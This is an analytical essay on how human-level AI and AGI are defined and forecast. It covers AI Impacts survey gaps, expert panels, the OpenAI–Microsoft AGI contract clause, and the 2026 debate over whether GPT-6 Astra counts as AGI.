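Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) could be resolved without a panel to interpret it, because the contest's organisers would either award the medal or not. But the contest had last run in 2019, two years before the question opened. The median forecast among five people was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and resolved it as "ambiguous", accepting no answer.

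Jones and Bergen reported that same year that GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, but without a contest no machine could win the medal. Anthony's question avoided this problem because he had asked for a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Judges can still run such a test, though they now have to decide for themselves how long the conversations should last and how many people the machine must fool.

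## Expert surveys that define human-level AI in two ways

Anthony's Metaculus question needed tests that a panel could one day check, but designers of an opinion survey can ask about human-level AI directly because nobody has to judge later whether the answers were right. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers this way four times since 2016, using two definitions that seem to describe almost the same event. In 2023, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 under one definition and by 2116 under the other.

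### Two definitions of nearly one thing

Katja Grace leads the surveys, which her team sends to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people responded in 2022. In 2023 the team added four venues, contacted about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays participants and keeps the invitation vague so that people who worry about AI are not much more likely than others to reply. Researchers who earned their first degree in Asia replied a little less often than average. They also expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

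*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, gives the exact wording of both definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For full automation of labour (FAOL), an occupation counts as fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when people could build machines that meet this standard for every occupation.

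Both definitions include instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

In every survey, researchers have dated FAOL much later than HLMI, although the definitions imply that it should come no later. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. FAOL is also slightly easier to meet as worded, because it requires only that the machines "could be built". Its definition calls an occupation "the task", which suggests that a job was meant to count as a large task.

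| Survey | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

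Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. The forecasts should not have moved in opposite directions if researchers had seen these as the same event.

### Where the gap might come from

The gap between the two forecasts must come from the questions, because AI Impacts assigns them to respondents at random. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would, and the two groups should have held similar opinions on average.

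Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people estimating a date for FAOL could allow for a war or a collapse in research. But this difference doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts well. Suppose the chance of full automation by 2116 would be 80% without a disaster. To lower it to 50%, people would have to expect a 38% chance of a disaster that permanently stops AI progress.

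The gap also appears too early for disasters to explain it. In 2023 the combined forecast reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 but of FAOL only by 2037. Hardly anyone can have expected science to be disrupted within four years.

The preceding questions are a better candidate explanation for the later dates given for full automation of labor (FAOL). Respondents who were asked about FAOL first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. After that, they couldn't consistently give an earlier date for the automation of all jobs.

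The HLMI question has no such step, so a person may picture an ordinary task and forget the hardest ones. If so, the later date is the more careful answer, because any milestone that includes the word "every" is reached in the slow last part of the S-curve. Nobody seems to have tested this by dropping those opening questions for some participants.

Other explanations concern how participants understood the words. In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that people might think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work. The jobs that participants named as the last to be automated are evidence against this. The most common group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. Of these three, only health care obviously involves much manual work. Participants also expected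 robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new house within 17, well before their date for HLMI.

People may instead think of a task as something narrow with clear instructions, and of a job as also including deciding what needs doing and coping when things go wrong. The survey has some evidence for this. Participants gave an even chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, but they thought AI researchers would be harder to replace than any of the 39 tasks on the list, the slowest of which they expected in 27 years. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a task counted as feasible if a top laboratory could manage it within a year at any price, while a machine that replaces a researcher also has to be cheaper than the researcher.

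Grace and colleagues also thought that some people might have read FAOL as a question about adoption, despite the instruction. They had watched test participants think aloud while answering, and the phrase "full automation of labour" suggests a world in which nobody works. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND review of AGI forecasts, where they describe FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question explicitly rules out.

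Slow adoption is unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. American factories took two to four decades to benefit from electricity, so even a 40-year delay would leave 29 years unexplained.

"We do not know what accounts for this gap," Grace and colleagues write in the journal version, which also leaves out the suggestions about physical work and adoption. They could hardly know from these surveys, because the two questions differ in their definitions, in the assumption about disruption and in what comes before them, and the answers can't separate these effects. To do that, AI Impacts would have to give some people a changed version, for example FAOL without the opening questions about jobs. It has preferred to keep the wording almost identical from year to year so that it can measure changes in opinion. This is a good reason, but it meant that the 2024 survey reproduced the gap without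 helping to explain it.

Based on the evidence so far, the opening questions and the narrow sense of "task" seem to be the most likely causes, and fear of disruption seems the least likely.

Another result from the 2023 survey bears on which date is closer to what researchers believe. Participants estimated how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had progressed since they joined it. Projecting that progress forward gave human-level performance in 19 years for the median participant, much closer to the 24 years they gave for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But the projection covers one area at a time and assumes a steady pace, so it doesn't show how long the last few difficult jobs would take.

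### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two forms. Half of the participants named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

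Here the definition was the same, but the dates still differed by a factor of two. The same thing happened in 2016 and 2022. One plausible reason is that a person who sees "50 years" on the form may take it as a sign that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, which is good evidence that opinion really had shifted.

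The form of the answer matters more for FAOL, because its date lies so far away. To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages all the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives FAOL a 10% chance within 10 years, 18% within 20 and 40% within 50. The simplest gamma curve fits these points almost exactly, and if *t* is the number of years from now, it is

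chance by year *t* = 1 − e^(−0.0102 × *t*)

This curve reaches 50% after 68 years, or in about 2091, although nobody asked this person about any year after 2073. If they had said 30% instead of 40% for the 50-year mark, and the earlier answers had fallen in proportion, the curve would reach 50% after 97 years, in about 2120, which is 29 years later. This sensitivity probably explains part of why the FAOL date has changed so much between surveys, and it is a reason to read 2116 as "not for a very long time" rather than as a particular year.

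Another survey organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, had trouble distinguishing a probability from a share of votes. In 2025 it asked its regular panel of experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) challenged that interpretation.

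The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is not the same as the probability of that scenario. Suppose everyone is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which about a quarter of the panel will call rapid and the rest moderate. Everyone would then answer about 23%, even though nobody was uncertain about AI. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the panel, the institute corrected the wording in its report.

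### Capability forecasts and growth forecasts

HLMI and FAOL are both capability milestones, at least by definition. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in March, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how they expect such capabilities to affect the economy. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups consisted of 69 academic economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers who work on AI, 38 superforecasters (forecasters with very good track records) and 401 members of the public.

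Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030:

- *Slow.* AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate.* AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- *Rapid.* AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, outdo all paralegals and customer service agents, and write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

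AI counted as having a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The instructions stressed that the descriptions were not about adoption, which regulation or practical difficulties might delay. Participants gave a probability for each description, then forecast the economy overall and under each description. This design separates forecasts of what AI will be able to do from forecasts of its economic effects.

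The rapid scenario is close to HLMI, though it covers "most" tasks and the AI Impacts definition covers "every" task. On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance. Yet the median forecast in all five groups was for US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in the usual medium-term forecasts and 1.7% in long-term ones.

Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and experts as a whole around 4%. At 3.5%, an economy doubles in size in about 20 years, compared with 28 at 2.5% and 41 at 1.7%. The experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

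These are large changes, but the United States had similar growth in the years after the Second World War. They also fall far short of transformative AI, which forecasters often take to mean growth about ten times as fast as now. So a person could believe that machines will soon outperform people at most things and still expect economic growth to stay within the historical range. The participants' reasons for not expecting faster growth included past experience with new technologies, an ageing population, slow adoption and shortages of infrastructure.

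Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the experts' disagreement came from each step. A person's overall growth forecast is an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Two people's overall forecasts can therefore differ because of the weights or the growth rates. The figures below are invented to illustrate this and assume 2% growth without rapid progress.

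| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 3.5% | 2.15% |
| Ben | 50% | 3.5% | 2.75% |
| Chloe | 30% | 3% | 2.3% |
| Dev | 30% | 10% | 4.4% |

Ana and Ben disagree a good deal about AI but little about growth. Chloe and Dev agree about AI, but their growth forecasts differ by more than two percentage points. The real experts were more like Chloe and Dev. Most of their disagreement about long-run outcomes was over the economic effects of very capable AI, and less was over how fast AI would improve. People also differed more within each group than the groups differed on average, so it would be wrong to describe this as a dispute between optimistic engineers and cautious economists.

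Economic theory allows this range. In some models, AI automates both production and research, which speed each other up, and growth keeps accelerating. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because most of the tasks it could take over had low value or were too hard to automate reliably.

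### What is left when the definitions match

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions account for much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants also recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how soon they thought it would arrive.

The review is less reliable about the size of the effect. Its main example is the 69-year gap from the 2023 survey, which it presents as the difference between FAOL and a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts never used that wording for HLMI. It comes from *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which went online in 2025 but reports survey answers from 2012 and 2013. That survey used the name HLMI for a much less demanding standard, and its participants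 gave an even chance of reaching it between 2040 and 2050.

The meaning of HLMI has continued to change. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that beats people at every *cognitive* task, so it no longer requires robots, and reports a median forecast of 2030. "HLMI by 2030" and "HLMI by 2042" may therefore refer to different milestones.

The review treats differences in definition and inconsistencies in how people answer together. Forecasters who date different milestones can both be right. But if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, 2047 and 2116 can't both be the right date for an even chance of it. That gap is an inconsistency in how people answer, and better definitions might not remove it. The difference between 17 and 34 years can't come from definitions, because both figures use the same one.

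A survey from spring 2026 shows that matching the milestones can even make the puzzle worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This is stricter than HLMI in requiring the system to beat very good workers, but easier in most other respects, because it leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks and lets the system cost more than a worker.

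The median expert nevertheless gave 2050, eight years later than the date the AI researchers had given for HLMI 16 months earlier. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance would reach 50% in roughly 2057.

Part of the explanation may be that AGI counts as having arrived only when most of the panel agree that it has, which could take a while. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, not just AI scientists. People with different backgrounds evidently give different dates for similar milestones, and changing the definition would not remove those differences.

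Forecasts for the automation of AI research also differ. Participants in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected it to be one of the last things to happen, some time after 2050. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team in the world. The two milestones are similar, and the superhuman researcher is if anything harder. Three years of new evidence explain only some of the difference, since the panel's experts were still giving 2050 for a broad version of AGI in May 2026.

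Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions of fact: whether today's methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and data alone, how quickly new abilities spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research. Karger's experts disagreed most on the second question. People with the same employer, training and data still answer all three differently.

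Disagreement of this kind is easier to settle when the milestone is a measurement. The institute's panel also forecast when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% success, on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected the best model to manage tasks of three to four hours by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In October, Todd (2026) scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

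## Artificial general intelligence: a contract clause and the claims of 2026

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave both 2047 and 2116 as the date for human-level AI, with no financial consequences. OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, had much more at stake in defining a similar milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). From 2019 until April 2026, their contract made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had arrived. Over those years they changed the test for AGI, then changed who applied it, and finally removed it. A little over four months later, OpenAI's president said it was reasonable to feel that the "AGI era" had begun, but by then the claim had no effect on payments between the two companies.

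### A mission statement becomes a contract term

The wording comes from OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether the systems have to beat average workers or the best ones, or whether "most" is measured by wages or hours. If office jobs took up 40% of the hours people work but earned 60% of the wages, a system that did every office job better than people would meet the definition if measured by wages, but not by hours.

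OpenAI made a promise that depended on this definition. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would therefore have to forecast AGI before the promise took effect, and two honest forecasters who read "most" differently could disagree about whether the trigger had been met.

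Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to sell AGI, so it offered to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the resulting clause, which would void Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology once AGI existed. The contract stayed private for years, until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement used the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word.

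The clause let OpenAI's board decide whether the milestone had been reached, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. OpenAI stood to gain from reaching it, so the vague wording mattered more than it would have if a neutral party had applied it.

### A hundred billion dollars

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a financial test for AGI. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, which OpenAI had capped at a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the earlier one about outperforming humans. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the addition protected Microsoft from an early declaration.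 Microsoft was already considering sums of this size in early 2023, according to planning documents cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that did only a small part of the economy's work. It could also build a machine that did nearly all of that work and earn very little, because rivals sold the same thing at close to cost. The test also depended on the systems' *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to make a forecast. It does make sense as a rule for when investors have received a sufficient return, which was probably its purpose.

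Other industries have learnt to avoid this sort of trigger. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster strikes. These bonds have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. In biotech mergers, the buyer may owe an extra payment if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a set date. A clairvoyant could apply either of these triggers, but not the phrase "most economically valuable work".

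### The panel, and the end of the clause

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's consent. The Decoder reported that Microsoft withheld it because it wanted the AGI clause removed. That August, The Decoder also noted, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", though OpenAI's most important contract still depended on it.

The two sides compromised on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too soon, and a panel is a reasonable answer to that worry. The new terms also made the declaration matter less:

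- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI.
- Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.
- Its exclusive rights, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

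The last of these still gave OpenAI a reason to want an early verdict. If it owed Microsoft a hypothetical $5 billion a year, a verdict two years sooner would have saved it $10 billion. The announcement gave no definition, so it is unclear what the panel would have had to look for.

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people about their own relationship. They said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, had not changed, but they again left out the definition itself.

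Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published new terms without the clause. Its payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

| Version | What someone had to decide | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether a system outperformed humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
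| 2023, as reported | Also whether OpenAI's systems could earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI, within that limit |
| October 2025 | Whether OpenAI was right to declare AGI | A panel of independent experts |
| April 2026 | Nothing, since the dates are fixed | Nobody |

Both companies gained something from the last version. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* traces the change to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. OpenAI won the freedom to sell through any cloud but gave up the 20% of revenue Microsoft had been paying it on sales of its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft lost its exclusive position, but its payments from OpenAI no longer depended on what OpenAI invented.

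In April the companies dropped the contract terms that depended on the AGI milestone but did not change the milestone. OpenAI still has the Charter, and its executives can still say that the company has done what it set out to do, but they no longer have to convince a panel.

### Definitions that someone could apply

Researchers meanwhile tried to define AGI in testable terms. The term spread in the 2000s as a contrast with "narrow" AI, which does one job, such as filtering spam. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* summarises the best-known attempt at a precise definition, "Levels of AGI", which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Their framework rates a system on two scales, how many cognitive tasks it can do and how well it does them. The chess computer Deep Blue did one task very well, while an early language model could do a great many tasks, but badly.

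Systems are compared with people who are skilled at each task, since those are the people who would normally be hired to do it. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "competent" one matches the median skilled person, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the top level is a system that outperforms everyone. The tasks include learning new skills and judging one's own confidence, but not physical work.

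The difficulty is that "a wide range" of tasks has no fixed size. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks and beats 95% of skilled people on six of them, 60% on two, and 20% on the last two. Testers could give it three different ratings based on the same results. The system is an expert AGI if six tasks make a wide range, a competent one if the range has to include eight, and only an emerging one if it has to include all ten.

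*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, removed some of this freedom by fixing the list. It defines AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists use to design intelligence tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the score, and the testers adapt questions from tests made for people. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

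According to Todd, GPT-5 was near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, and far below it in speed, memory, vision and hearing. A single total can hide this unevenness. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing memories would score 90%, the same as one that scored 90% in all ten. The second would be close to an educated adult, while the first would be more like a brilliant person with amnesia. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough, because some human abilities are hard to test.

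Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of today's AI, chose tasks instead of abilities. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten things by then:

1. Follow a new film, say when to laugh, and explain the characters' motives.
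2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short, engaging biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language request.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
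8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide the bet. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

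Some of these tasks are much harder than others. A reader commenting under the bet pointed out that few people could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so a machine that could would be well past AGI. Marcus and Brundage acknowledge this, since they drew the list from one essay about AGI and another about matching leading humans. A system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score only seven, so Brundage can't win without at least one of them. The bet is also easier than most definitions in one way, because its terms refer to "AI systems" in the plural. Ten separate programs could win it together, which Anthony's question on Metaculus rules out.

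### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he particularly emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer.

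When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer a contract trigger but a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel of experts. OpenAI's launch materials contained no formal claim either.

*The OpenAI Mission*, a 2019 post by Brockman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, defined AGI more precisely, as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, Brockman's 2026 claim would need evidence about most of the work people do. He could instead have meant that future historians will date AGI to this period, which is a prediction and may well come true.

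On Sunday 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he first posted that Astra was trained on 300,000 Nvidia chips, then deleted the post and gave the number as 100,000. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he wanted 400,000 of the chips online, and that he had recently treated the term "AGI" as more or less meaningless. His remarks about AGI in March had already caused a stir.

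Marcus asked about Huang's financial interest and called the announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The complaint is fair, because neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. But having an interest doesn't make a claim false, and Marcus also has money and reputation at stake in the opposite answer, though less than Huang does.

### One model, two scores

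The best evidence for the claim was the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark puts a system into simple turn-based games it has never seen, with no instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. People can solve all of the games.

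ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model.

With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra lost its private reasoning after each move and could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the "provider adapter", used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra. They preserved its private reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the history when it grew long.

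| How much reasoning the testers allowed | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with its memory intact and the least reasoning than with only its notes and the most reasoning. This helps explain why people disagreed about what the model had achieved. The summary on OpenAI's launch page gives the 99.9% figure, and Brockman announced that the benchmark was "saturated". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argued that the figure needs a caveat whenever anyone quotes it.

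The caveat is right, but it doesn't make the lower score the real one. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which is also the fairer way to compare companies. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves. Before Astra came out, Todd argued that AGI doesn't exist yet if AI lacks the supporting software it needs to act as a general agent. The same argument favours Astra here, because the adapter exists and customers don't buy the model without software around it.

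ARC Prize also compared the number of moves. It had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median for each level among those who finished it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The median leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the result stronger.

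"Efficiently" could also refer to money or training data, which the number of moves within a game doesn't measure. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human testers earned about $13 per game they attempted. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and one of the early AGI researchers, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as wanting a system that has read far less than people have and learns better than they do.

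### Why a full score wouldn't prove it

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturating it would not prove AGI. The organisation gave its reason before any model came close, which matters for the charge of moving the goalposts. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect, which is seldom true of running a business or bringing up a child. Failing the test would show that a system can't learn some things people learn easily, but passing shows only that it can learn things of this kind.

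This was the third benchmark in the series, and ARC Prize is already working on the next. The stated purpose is to measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI, though a critic could object that a test replaced whenever a machine passes it can never confirm that AGI has arrived. On the stated view, AGI arrives when nobody can devise another test that ordinary people pass and machines fail. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, put it bluntly in September, saying he'd eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

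Walsh's criterion has a weakness as a milestone, because people may fail to find a counterexample even if one exists. Forecasters would also have to say how long to search before giving up.

### Where the verdicts part

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests proposed over the decades. The paper starts from the position that no empirical test is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's game, the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and a test of whether a machine could do the jobs that people do for pay.

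For Turing's game, the Society credits Astra with results from earlier OpenAI models, which it calls "prior GPT evidence". Astra could very probably pass too, but relying on those results is the same shortcut as crediting one system with three models' results on the Metaculus question. The Society was stricter about mathematics. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form a computer could check. The Society treats this as evidence of what OpenAI can build, and warns against crediting Astra with the other model's discovery.

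| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Is Astra AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Completes many office tasks, but fails many others | No |
| DeepMind's levels | Far above most people in some areas, weaker in others | "Emerging" at least; "competent" depends on the range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 scored 57%, and memory was a weak point | Probably not yet |
| Marcus and Brundage | One or two tasks of the eight required, by Marcus's count | No |
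| ARC Prize | Near-perfect on one kind of game, with its own memory | Not shown |
| Any system that isn't narrow | Does an open-ended range of tasks | Yes, but so did models years earlier |

Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition depends on results like those Business Standard collected. Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on a test of operating a computer and 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and it scored 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores don't measure the share of the economy's work that Astra can do, and comparing it with humans would require human scores on the same tasks. They are, however, relevant to whether Astra is "highly autonomous". If it has a 72.6% chance of completing each computer task, and the chances are independent, it would complete five in a row without human checks about 20% of the time. Even perfect scores on all three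 tests would not cover physical work.

The percentages don't reflect Astra's speed, which also counts in its favour. It took about 40 minutes on each computer task, compared with 75 for OpenAI's previous model. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. An employer might well count that extra speed as outperforming him.

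On DeepMind's scale, Astra's rating depends on how many of its predecessors' weaknesses it has overcome. Todd wrote that those models were worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, at navigating websites, and at dealing with people who were trying to cheat them. Astra's computer skills suggest that the gap in navigating websites is now much smaller, but a benchmark of 40-minute tasks can't show whether the other two have closed. The consultancy Forrester was satisfied, and titled its assessment *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

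Forrester also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus helped write, uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, some of which are far beyond such a person. The accusation is partly right. Marcus had published the tasks almost two years earlier, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. But he had endorsed two standards, and he answered with the harder one. A fairer reply to Huang would have been Astra's score on the paper's ten abilities.

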